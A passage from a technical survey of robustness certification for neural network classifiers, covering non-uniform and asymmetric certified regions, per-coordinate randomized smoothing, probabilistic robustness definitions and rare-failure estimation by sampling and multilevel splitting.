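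| | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The ratio is larger after adversarial training in all three cases. By analogy with the linear formula, this suggests that these networks rely more heavily on some pixels than on others, and Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that they ignore irrelevant pixels. In a network trained to tell a 1 from a 7, the limits are tightest near the top of the image, where a 7 has its horizontal stroke. But the optimisation does not require the box to contain the cube, so the box may allow smaller changes to the most sensitive pixels than the cube does.

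For a linear classifier, the largest box has the same shape at every input. Liu and colleagues found that the shape was also nearly the same across images in their MNIST networks. The average cosine similarity between the box widths for two different images was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after adversarial training. They suggest using the common shape to measure how robust each feature is.

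### Separate limits for increases and decreases

A box centred on the input still sets the same limit on increases and decreases in each feature. Li, Ji and colleagues illustrate this limitation in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* with a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 whose label changes at 0.5. At the input 0.3, the largest safe symmetric interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, while separate limits extend it to the full range from 0 to 0.5.

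Amoeba maximises the volume of a box with separate lower and upper limits for each feature, using interval bounds and the same kind of optimisation. For one ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network, the geometric mean width was 1.41 times that of the cube and 1.33 times that of the symmetric box. Each image took 1.53 seconds, compared with 1.43 seconds for the symmetric box.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the advantage in volume is unlimited. If only decreases lower the lead, both features can increase indefinitely without changing the label, so the region has infinite volume unless the data's valid range bounds it. However, the region may not protect any better against decreases.

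Li and colleagues also use the widths to guide attacks towards the most sensitive pixels. On a convolutional MNIST network, this reduced the average sum of absolute pixel changes in one attack from 28.8 to 19.5, compared with 22.7 with symmetric boxes. The attack still succeeded on every image, but its average $\ell_2$ size rose from 2.22 to 3.04, so the guided attack is stronger only if the attacker's limit is on the sum of absolute changes.

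They dispute that the regions have a common shape. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest widths, while the pixels that matter for the label have small ones. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one pattern must be moved, and how far, to turn it into another. For an adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network, the regions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the average Wasserstein distance between them was 0.057, larger than the 0.045 between images of different digits. Adversarial training made the regions more alike in most of their fully connected networks but less alike in the convolutional ones. A shape that suits one image may therefore suit another badly.

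### Regions based on what an attacker can change

The boxes above describe what a particular classifier withstands. They can't serve as a requirement, because designers could then tailor the test to their own classifier. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), instead define the region from the data and from knowledge of the attacker. They train networks on perturbations that satisfy

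$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ determines how much of the budget a change in each direction uses up.

The simplest alternative to a ball is a mask that allows changes only to features an attacker can alter. Another alternative limits the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. If two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 has a length of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 has a length of 4.47. The region therefore allows larger changes when they follow the usual relations between features, such as a loan applicant's age and number of dependents.

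A third version allows larger perturbations to features that correlate more strongly with the label. This is the reverse of the largest safe box, which allows influential features the smallest perturbations, but it makes sense as a requirement because an attacker gains most from changing those features. One variant uses Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a network's output. Those values come from a trained network, so this variant is not independent of the classifier.

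Erdemir and colleagues gave every training method about the same average $\ell_2$ perturbation size and tested the networks with attacks that other researchers had designed. For Windows malware, the attacks add bytes to the file without changing what the program does, which affects only three groups among the program's 2,381 features. All the non-uniform regions protected better than the ball at every perturbation size tested. The Mahalanobis region based on harmless programs came closest to the expert's mask at all but the largest size.

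On malicious PDF files, the network detected 11.1% of attacked files after standard training, 87.4% after training with the ball and 92.9% after training with the Mahalanobis region. Training with the ball and with the Mahalanobis region gave almost the same accuracy on unaltered files. Non-uniform training also did better at every size in a test on credit applications, but that test had only 155 adversarial examples, so small differences in its results mean little.

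For detecting spam accounts on Twitter, the Mahalanobis region helped even against ordinary attacks that treat all features alike. At an average training perturbation of 1, the detection rate rose from 52.8% to 61.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 53.2% to 88.8% against DeepFool. Both attacks search for small perturbations and ran with default settings, so a better-tuned attack might narrow the gap.

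Erdemir and colleagues also claim that non-uniform regions give better certificates. For a network trained with the ball, a linear-programming verifier certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts on a ball and 80.2% on the Mahalanobis region with the same $\epsilon$. This doesn't support the claim, because the regions differ in shape and size, and the second may be an easier requirement. A fair comparison tests both networks on the same region. Non-uniform training raised the certified share from 34.7% to 43.0% on the ball, but only from 80.2% to 81.3% on the Mahalanobis region.

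### Noise that differs by coordinate

Randomized smoothing certifies an ellipsoid if each coordinate has its own noise level $\sigma_i$. The proof is a change of variables. Divide each coordinate by its noise level, and let a new base classifier multiply the coordinates back before it applies $f$. In the new coordinates the noise has level 1 everywhere, so Cohen's theorem guarantees the label in a ball of radius $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the original coordinates, that ball becomes the ellipsoid

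$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2<\Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2 .$$

For two coordinates with noise levels of 0.25 and 1, and $p_A=0.99$, the ellipsoid extends 0.58 along the first and 2.33 along the second. The largest ball inside it has radius 0.58, which depends on the smaller noise level.

One fixed set of noise levels may suit some images and not others. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, therefore fit the levels to each image by maximising the proxy radius

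$$\tilde R=\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\sigma_i\Big)^{1/d},$$

which is proportional to the $d$-th root of the ellipsoid's volume. In the two-coordinate example it is 1.16. The ellipsoid should also contain the ball that the earlier search by Alfarra and colleagues finds with equal noise in all coordinates. The program starts from that solution and takes 100 gradient steps on a relaxed version of the problem.

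The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with Cohen's method. For all three methods, the first two columns of results use the largest ball inside the certified region.

| Noise | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.0 | Mean radius | Mean proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51% | 27% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Fitted, equal in all coordinates | 62% | 39% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
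| Fitted, separate for each coordinate | 77% | 53% | 1.449 | 1.772 |

Fitting each coordinate enlarged the ball as well as the ellipsoid, but not in every case. With another training method, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 fell from 40% to 34%. This can happen because the search only approximately enforces the requirement that the ellipsoid contain the earlier ball.

Noise fitted to each image has the soundness problem described earlier. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this and store earlier answers to address it. They recommend the method for offline use, where speed matters less.

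### Which classifier does the certificate cover?

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) claim that their method needs no memory. It extends the change of variables to several noise distributions and norms. It also allows the noise to have a nonzero average $\mu$, which shifts the image before the base classifier labels it. In the strongest version, small networks calculate both $\mu(x)$ and the noise levels $\sigma(x)$ from the image.

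Their Theorem 7 states that the label stays the same within the resulting ellipsoid because the noise depends only on the clean input $x$. For a given $x$, let

$$g_x(z)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big[f(z+\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\eta)=c\big],$$

where $\eta$ is noise of level 1 and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This classifier uses the noise fitted to $x$ for every input $z$. The printed proof contains a slip, since its map scales the image along with the noise, but that is easy to repair. The theorem then correctly shows that $g_x(x+\delta)=g_x(x)$.

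Each test image, however, has a different $g_x$. The published prediction algorithm calculates the noise from the image it receives, so on an attacked image it runs $g_{x+\delta}$. To guarantee the deployed system's robustness, Theorem 7 would have to show that $g_{x+\delta}(x+\delta)=g_x(x)$, and it does not. Hong and colleagues reply that the region "conceptually ensures robustness" for $x$ and that nobody needs to add noise to perturbed inputs. But running $g_x$ on an attacked image requires the clean image, and someone who has the clean image can classify that instead.

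With an extreme choice of the shift, $g_x$ can have a large certified radius even though the deployed system is easy to attack. Suppose $f$ recognises one prototype image of each label even under strong noise. Let an undefended network $k$ label the input, and let $\mu(x)$ be the prototype for $k(x)$ minus $x$. The shift then moves every image onto a prototype, so the vote is almost unanimous and the certified radius is large. But the deployed system always returns $k$'s label, so it is as easy to attack as $k$. Hong and colleagues observed that their network produces large shifts, though this doesn't establish that it behaves like the example.

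On CIFAR-10 they report a certified accuracy of 68% at a radius of 2.0, compared with 27% for the best earlier method in their table, but these figures apply to a different classifier for each image. They also understate ANCER's accuracy at a radius of 1.0, listing 34% when it reached 53% on networks trained by Cohen's method.

Two other versions avoid the problem by using the same noise distribution for every image. One increases the noise from the centre of the image towards its edges, and the other learns a single noise map for the whole dataset. Theorem 2 of Hong and colleagues covers both without further argument. The learned map improved certified accuracy modestly when measured by radius and much more when measured by volume. The centre-to-edge pattern helped slightly on one dataset but did worse than equal noise across pixels on CIFAR-10.

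The certified selector of Sun and colleagues could probably also choose among several fixed noise maps. The guarantee would then hold only where the selector's ball and the chosen ellipsoid overlap, which would cut off most of the ellipsoid's long axes.

### How to compare regions of different shapes

A region that contains another is the better certificate, and Eiras and colleagues use containment as their definition. Often neither region contains the other, as with the square and the box in the two-feature example, so researchers compare their volumes instead.

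In high dimensions, small differences in width produce large differences in volume. Widening a region by 1% in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. Li and colleagues describe their gain of 1.41 in average width as a gain of $1.41^{784}$ in volume, which is about $10^{117}$. The proxy radius removes this inflation by taking the $d$-th root of the volume, but it barely changes when a region is narrower in only a few coordinates. Halving the region's width in ten CIFAR-10 coordinates lowers the proxy radius by only 0.2%, even though an attacker may need only those ten.

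A certified region can also gain volume by extending in directions that no attacker uses. In an ImageNet experiment with $\ell_1$ certificates, fitting each coordinate separately raised the mean proxy radius from 0.729 to 1.513, while the mean certified radius went from 0.729 to 0.730. The certified regions became much larger, but the guarantee against an attacker with an ordinary $\ell_1$ budget barely changed.

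It seems better to fix the attacker's region first and then measure how much it can grow before it leaves the certified region. If the attacker's region is a ball, this measurement is the usual certified radius. If an attacker can change the second feature 100 times as easily as the first, the natural shape is a rectangle with those proportions, which can grow to fill the box in the two-feature example exactly.

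Treating all features equally, as a ball does, is a choice of threat model, although it can be defended as a way to avoid arbitrary decisions about which features matter. Equal treatment is reasonable for photographs, where every pixel has the same unit and an attacker can usually change all of them. In a credit application, however, a change of 1 means something different for income than for the number of dependents. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the units comparable, but it also sets how much an attacker may change each feature.

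A region based on domain knowledge can leave out real attacks if that knowledge is wrong or incomplete. The malware mask suits attacks that add bytes to a file, but it doesn't train the classifier against changes to the other features. The attack on PDF files could also remove and swap objects, so a mask based only on additions might have missed part of it.

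## What does it mean to be robust with high probability?

A certified region of any shape must exclude every point that the classifier labels differently from the original input. If such points are very rare, random noise almost never lands on one. Probabilistic robustness measures the share of perturbations that change the label. For a noisy camera, this share can matter more than the distance to the nearest differently labeled point.

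### Failure probability, tolerance and radius

Let $Q_s$ be a distribution of perturbations of size at most $s$, such as the uniform distribution on a ball. The failure probability at an input $x$ is

$$P_{\text{fail}}(x,s)=\mathbb P_{\delta\sim Q_s}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big].$$

The classifier is probabilistically robust at $x$ if its failure probability, the chance that a random perturbation of $x$ changes the label, is at most the tolerance $\rho$. If 60 of 10,000 noisy copies of an image get a different label, the failure probability is about 0.6%, which is acceptable at a tolerance of 1% but not at 0.1%. The probabilistic radius is the largest perturbation size up to which the failure probability stays within the tolerance.

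Two papers measure robustness by the share of the ball's volume that has the wrong label. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) calls this share adversarial density, and *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) requires it to stay below a limit. For a correctly classified input, the share equals the probability of failure under uniform noise, but few real sensors produce uniform noise. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allow other distributions.

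Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the name "probabilistic robustness" for something else. They draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the data distribution, keep the pair only if the inputs are close together, and require that

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|$$

with high probability, where $F$ is the vector of scores and $k$ a chosen constant. This gives one verdict for the whole network instead of a radius for each input. It also concerns scores, so a pair on opposite sides of a decision boundary can pass. The definition suits settings without an attacker, where both inputs arise naturally, but two independently drawn photographs are almost never within a small distance of each other. Mangal and colleagues suggest a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, and they report no experiments.

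The table translates the symbols.

| Source | Tolerance | Size | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | $\varepsilon$ | $r$ | a point in the ball |
| Baluta and colleagues | $\theta$ | $\epsilon$ | a point in the ball |
| Zhang and Sun | $\kappa$ | $\epsilon$ | a perturbation |
| Wang and colleagues | none | $\gamma$ | a perturbation |
| Mangal and colleagues | $\epsilon$ | $\delta$ | a pair of nearby inputs |

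Wang and colleagues average the probability of a correct label over all inputs, so they need no tolerance. Zhang and Sun instead report probabilistic robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose failure probability is within the tolerance. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose a classifier labels two inputs correctly, and their failure probabilities are 0 and 20%. The average is 10%, the same as if both had 10%. At a tolerance of 10%, however, probabilistic robust accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

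### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose an input lies at distance $t$ from a flat decision boundary in $d$ dimensions, and perturbations are uniform on a sphere of radius $r$. An adversary needs a perturbation only slightly longer than $t$, pointed straight at the boundary. A random perturbation changes the label only if its component in that direction exceeds $t$. The squares of its $d$ components add up to $r^2$, so a typical component is about $r/\sqrt d$. In high dimensions it nearly follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation, which gives

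$$P_{\text{fail}}\approx 1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{t\sqrt d}{r}\Big),\qquad r_\rho\approx\frac{t\sqrt d}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)} .$$

Here $r_\rho$ is the probabilistic radius and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, as in randomized smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, and at a tolerance of 1% the denominator is 2.33, so the probabilistic radius is about $24\,t$. A random perturbation about 24 times as long as the shortest adversarial one therefore leaves the predicted class unchanged with 99% probability.

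The table gives the probabilistic radius as a multiple of $t$.

| Dataset | Coordinates | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 43 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 346 | 191 | 143 | 93 |

Lowering the tolerance from 1% to one in a million only halves the radius. At a perturbation size of $2t$ on CIFAR-10, the failure probability is below $10^{-190}$, so no testable tolerance gives a radius close to the adversary's distance. Sampling from the whole ball instead of its surface changes little, because in 3,072 dimensions almost all of the volume lies just beneath the surface.

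Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the ratio also depends on the weights. When each pixel value changes by a uniform random amount, the probabilistic radius at 1% is about 41 times the adversary's distance if all 3,072 values count equally, and 1.02 times if a single value decides the label.

Real networks do not follow the flat model closely. For an 18-layer network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found an average $\ell_\infty$ probabilistic radius of 59/255 at a tolerance of 1% and 73/255 at 20%. The radius grew by a factor of 1.24, whereas a flat boundary would give a factor of 2.8. Once the noise is strong enough to cause failures, a small increase in noise makes them common.

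### What a tolerance promises

A failure probability applies to one random draw. If a camera takes 30 frames a second with independent noise and the failure probability is 1%, the classifier outputs a different label about once every three seconds. Whether that matters depends on the system. Huang and colleagues point out that a driving system that mistakes a car for a truck can still avoid it, so they let the user list several acceptable labels and count only other labels as failures.

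Wang and colleagues also want the definition to cover unsophisticated attackers who try random noise. An attacker who tries once succeeds with at most the tolerated failure probability. But if that probability is 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts can have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance small, the tolerated probability would have to be far below one divided by the number of attempts.

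A low failure probability gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows the network. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, uniform noise of up to 8/255 changed an average of 0.7% of a ResNet18's correct CIFAR-10 predictions, while a ten-step attack of the same size changed 93.7%.

For the same network, proven radii are also much smaller than probabilistic ones. Huang and colleagues report that, for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, most proven $\ell_\infty$ radii were below 2/255, while 70% of the inputs had a failure probability below 0.1% at a radius of 18.49/255. The verifier's loose bounds account for part of this gap.

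The probabilistic radius may still help to rank inputs. In the flat model it is a fixed multiple of the adversary's distance, so both give the same ranking. Baluta and colleagues compared the two on 38 networks, using a tolerance of 0.1% and 25 images per network. The probabilistic radius had an average correlation of 0.86 with the distances found by one standard attack and 0.84 with those found by another, although the correlation for individual networks fell as low as 0.39.

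They suggest using the probabilistic radius to compare networks, but these correlations are across images within one network. Their illustration shows how the ranking of two networks could reverse. One has its nearest error further from the input, but errors fill most of the ball beyond that distance. The other has a sliver of errors close to the input and few elsewhere. An adversary would rather attack the second network, but random noise causes errors more often in the first.

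### Random noise in the proof of a worst-case claim

Randomized smoothing also measures how often noise changes a label, but its certificate rules out any label change by the smoothed classifier within the certified radius, so it is not a probabilistic definition of robustness. Zhang and Sun mistakenly cite Cohen and colleagues for a definition that allows up to 50% adversarial examples in the neighbourhood. The 50% is the share of the vote that a label needs to win.

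In the flat-boundary example, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=t/2.33$ changes the base classifier's label 1% of the time, and on a CIFAR-10 image this noise has a length of about $24\,t$. The probabilistic claim is that the base classifier keeps its label under 99% of such noise. Cohen's formula converts the same 99% into a certified radius of $2.33\,\sigma=t$ for the smoothed classifier. Both claims could remain true if the base classifier also had a tiny pocket of wrong labels right next to the input, but an adversary could use that pocket to defeat the base classifier.

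Baluta and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on PixelDP, an earlier defence that averages a network's answers over random noise and certifies a worst-case $\ell_2$ radius. On 25 CIFAR-10 images, they report that fewer than 1% of perturbations were adversarial at five times the certified radius. Their test allows an error margin of one percentage point, so it guarantees only that the rate is below 2%. This result does not extend the worst-case certificate. It is also undemanding, since a flat boundary at the certified radius would give a failure probability below $10^{-27}$ at five times that distance.

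### When nobody knows the noise

The radius of $24\,t$ assumes that every direction is equally likely. Suppose instead that only the lighting changes, making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount with equal probability. If that direction is perpendicular to the boundary, half of all perturbations longer than $t$ change the label, so the probabilistic radius at 1% is $t$. The radius is unlimited if the direction is parallel to the boundary, because the label never changes. For noise that varies independently in 100 directions, one of them perpendicular to the boundary, the radius is about $4.3\,t$.

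Someone therefore has to justify the distribution for each application, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is often infeasible. They propose to specify a set of admissible distributions and report the result for the worst of them:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb P_{\delta\sim Q}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big],$$

where $y$ is the true label and every distribution in $\mathcal Q$ stays within the perturbation limit. They prove that this is at least the failure probability under any one admissible distribution and at most 1 or 0 according to whether an adversary can succeed. If $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution, including those that always return the same perturbation, the definition becomes the worst-case one. Everything that distinguishes it from an attack therefore depends on which distributions the set leaves out.

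A small network searches the set of permitted perturbations by producing a Gaussian mixture, a blend of several bell-shaped distributions. The mixture can be the same for every image, or depend on the true label, the image's features or both. Perturbations are drawn from it at low resolution, enlarged smoothly to the size of the image, and limited to the permitted range. Training adjusts the mixture to shrink the true label's lead over other labels on correctly classified training images. The network is then fixed, fresh perturbations are drawn for the test images, and the changed labels are counted.

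The table shows the average failure probability on correctly classified images at 16/255. The learned mixture has seven components and depends on both label and image. The last column is the share of labels that AutoAttack changed.

| Dataset | Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 23.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 13.2% | 100% |
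| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 41.4% | 99.98% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 46.8% | 100% |

The failure probability under uniform noise can be much lower than under other noise of the same maximum size. On TinyImageNet, the classifier fails almost ten times as often under the learned noise as under uniform noise.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it is only a lower bound on the worst failure probability. Like a successful attack, a learned distribution proves that failures can be at least this likely, and a better search might find a distribution that makes them more likely. Their theorem shows that training converges, but not that it finds the worst distribution.

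A noise mixture that may depend on the image can also ignore it, so allowing this dependence cannot lower the worst failure probability. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, the paper reports 26.8% failures for noise that ignored both image and label, but only 15.8% for noise that depended on the image. Noise that depended on the label alone caused 35.1% failures, while noise that could use both caused 23.7%. The image-dependent mixtures were therefore not the worst possible. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative estimates.

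The comparison between networks is uncertain for the same reason. ResNet50 appears much more robust than ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but its failure probability rose from 13.2% to 19.9% when the search against it used image features from ResNet18 instead of ResNet50. This increase removes most of the difference between the two networks.

The proposal would be more useful in practice if the set of noise distributions were based on knowledge of the actual sensor. An engineer might know that the noise is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation in some range and limited correlation between neighbouring pixels, and could then look for the worst case among the distributions that fit this description. The Gaussian mixtures in the experiments are convenient to train, but they are not based on a particular source of noise.

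### Why a larger ball can fail less often

A larger ball contains every adversarial example in a smaller ball around the same input, but its failure probability can still be lower, because most of the points it adds may be safe.

Suppose a classifier in the plane gives the wrong label only in a ring between distances 1 and 1.2 from the input, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a disc of radius $s$ around the input. The failure probability is zero up to $s=1$, rises to 31% at $s=1.2$, and then falls towards zero as $0.44/s^2$. At a tolerance of 10%, the classifier passes for radii up to 1.05, fails from there to 2.10, and passes at every larger radius.

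Huang and colleagues define the radius as the largest size at which the classifier passes, which is infinite in this example. Also requiring it to pass at every smaller size gives a radius of 1.05. This stricter definition is safer when noise strength can vary, because a classifier certified for strong noise under the first definition might fail under weaker noise.

Their bisection search assumes that failures become more common as the ball grows, which they say is usually true but unproven. In the ring example, a search between 0 and 3 starts at 1.5, where the classifier fails, and ends near 1.05, while a search between 0 and 8 starts at 4, where the classifier passes, and ends near 8. A careful search has to test many ball sizes and could still miss a narrow range of failures between two of them.

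The assumption clearly fails around misclassified inputs. If the network's scores are continuous and one label scores strictly highest at such an input, every point close enough to it gets the same wrong label, so the failure fraction, measured against the true label, is 100% in a small enough ball. But for a network called RegNetX, Huang and colleagues found that 4.18% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images had a failure fraction below 1% in a ball of size 52.86/255.

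One of their averages also looks wrong. Raising the tolerance cannot reduce any input's true radius under either definition, but the mean radius for DenseNet121 falls from 64.31/255 at a tolerance of 15% to 61.75/255 at 20%. Sampling errors may explain the drop, or the bisection may have converged to different crossings.

### The limit set by ambiguous labels

Some images have no certain label. If 70% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 30% call it a dog, even the Bayes optimal classifier must disagree with 30% of them. Zhang and Sun ask how much this uncertainty limits probabilistic robust accuracy.

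Their Theorem 3.7 bounds it by the best worst-case robust accuracy in a smaller ball. For uniform noise in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of size $s$, the smaller size is

$$s'=s\,\big(1-(2\rho)^{1/d}\big).$$

The bound follows from how much the balls around two inputs can overlap. Suppose two inputs with different predicted labels are both within the tolerance. Every point in the overlap has a label that differs from the prediction for at least one of the inputs, so the overlap can fill at most a fraction $2\rho$ of either ball. The inputs must therefore be at least $2s'$ apart. A nearest-neighbour rule, like the one in Yang and colleagues' separation proof, can then keep the label constant within distance $s'$ of each input.

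At a tolerance of 10%, $s'$ is $0.55\,s$ in two dimensions but only $0.0005\,s$ on CIFAR-10. If $s$ is 2/255, the smaller ball allows changes of about a thousandth of one pixel step. Such a weak requirement hardly reduces the best possible accuracy. By Theorem 3.8, the best probabilistic robust accuracy never falls as the tolerance grows, and it lies between the best worst-case robust accuracy at size $s$ and the best ordinary accuracy.

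Zhang and Sun also claim that an optimal classifier must return the most common label in each input's neighbourhood, and that voting among neighbours always improves probabilistic robust accuracy. Their proof changes the label at one point and keeps its neighbours' labels fixed, but voting changes those labels too. Suppose a classifier in the plane returns red throughout the square test ball around a single red input, and blue elsewhere. Its failure probability is zero, so it is already optimal. Near the corners of the square, most neighbours are blue, so voting turns 39% of the square blue and the input fails at a tolerance of 10%.

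The same gap affects their Theorem 3.4, which says that under an optimal classifier every probabilistically robust input is safe from all perturbations in a smaller ball. Where no data occur, an optimal classifier can mislabel a tiny region at any distance from the input. The overlap argument doesn't use this theorem, so the accuracy bound still holds, but it gives no worst-case guarantee for a trained network.

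In Zhang and Sun's experiments, voting over 100 noisy copies helped in all 12 tests, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. The tests used a tolerance of 10% on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two artificial datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network trained for probabilistic robustness reached 90.63%, or 90.77% with voting. They report that it came within 0.2 points of the estimated limit for probabilistic robustness, which was more than 27 points above the estimated limit for worst-case robustness. On one artificial dataset, however, the probabilistic limit was close to the worst-case limit and over 20 points below the limit for ordinary accuracy.

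The estimated limit of about 91% on probabilistic robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 is probably too low. The best undefended networks label nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and weak random noise rarely changes a network's answers. Wang and colleagues found that uniform noise of up to 4/255 changed an average of 0.29% of a ResNet18's correct labels, so at most 2.9% of those images can have had a failure probability above 10%. A network with 99% accuracy and similar stability would have a probabilistic robust accuracy of about 96%, well above the estimated limit. The theorem concerns the true data distribution, and the error most likely lies in Zhang and Sun's estimate of that distribution.

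## How is a small probability of failure estimated or bounded?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw random perturbations and count how many change the label. The number of draws needed depends on how rare failures are, not on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

Suppose that $n$ independent draws contain no failure. If the failure probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of error that the tester accepts. The data rule out every $p$ for which $e^{-pn}$ is below $\alpha$, so with confidence $1-\alpha$

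$$p\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 99.9% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 6.9, so it takes about 6.9 million draws without a failure to show that the failure probability is below one in a million. On the ImageNet networks that Baluta and colleagues tested, a draw took about 0.003 seconds, so the test would take nearly six hours per image. A test that tolerates one failure needs 9.2 million draws.

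Estimating the probability takes more draws than bounding it. After $k$ failures, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt k$, so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures. If failures occur once in a million draws, this takes about 100 million draws.

### The chance of a failure and the chance of a wrong answer

In the formula, $p$ is the probability that a random perturbation causes a failure, and $\alpha$ is the maximum probability that the test gives a false bound on $p$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to one in a million only doubles the number of draws needed, while reducing the bound on $p$ by the same factor multiplies the number of draws by a thousand.

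Papers use the word "confidence" for two different quantities. When Baluta and colleagues report 99% confidence, they mean that $\alpha$ is 0.01. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports results "with at least a 99.99% confidence", meaning that at least 99.99% of perturbations leave the label unchanged. It derives this figure mathematically, without sampling, so there is no $\alpha$.

The chance of at least one false bound also grows with the number of images tested. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 10,000 images, we can expect up to ten false bounds. For all the bounds to be true with 99.9% confidence, each image needs 16.1 million draws instead of 6.9 million.

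### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 for simulating particle transmission, reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Their version follows the correct label's lead over its strongest competitor, which reaches zero where the label changes. With their usual settings, each round works as follows:

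1. Calculate the lead for 10,000 random perturbations.
2. Keep the 1,000 perturbations with the smallest leads. The largest lead among them becomes the level for this round.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of 1,000 steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or raises the lead above the level.

The walk spreads the copies over the region below the level, and the next round starts from their new positions. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions that survive each round. The table shows an example with six rounds and made-up leads.

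| Round | Level of the lead | Share at or below it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1/10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1/10 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1/10 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1/10 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/10 | 0.000001 |

Each round requires up to 10 million network evaluations, so this case takes up to 60 million. If the samples within a round were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million draws for the same precision, so splitting takes about a third as many evaluations here. Its advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes 12 rounds and up to 120 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need about 90 trillion draws for the same precision.

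If no perturbation in the ball changes the label, the levels never reach zero and the basic method runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen cut-off, and report zero.

Splitting was tested on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of the properties can fail and 328 cannot. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest failures and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for a typical run of splitting.

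On larger image networks, splitting and plain sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. For a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, a splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while plain sampling took about an hour. Splitting needed longer random walks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for similar accuracy. For the rarest failures on these networks, there was no independent value to check the splitting estimates against.

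Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network during certified training at perturbation sizes up to 0.1. The training made failures rarer at 0.2, but at 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. Robustness to random noise at one size therefore did not always extend to larger sizes.

### Failures that splitting can miss

When splitting finds a failure, it proves that the label can change, just as a successful attack does. But a result of zero does not rule out failures. Webb and colleagues warn that these may occupy a region with a probability below the cut-off, or even one with no volume, which random draws never hit.

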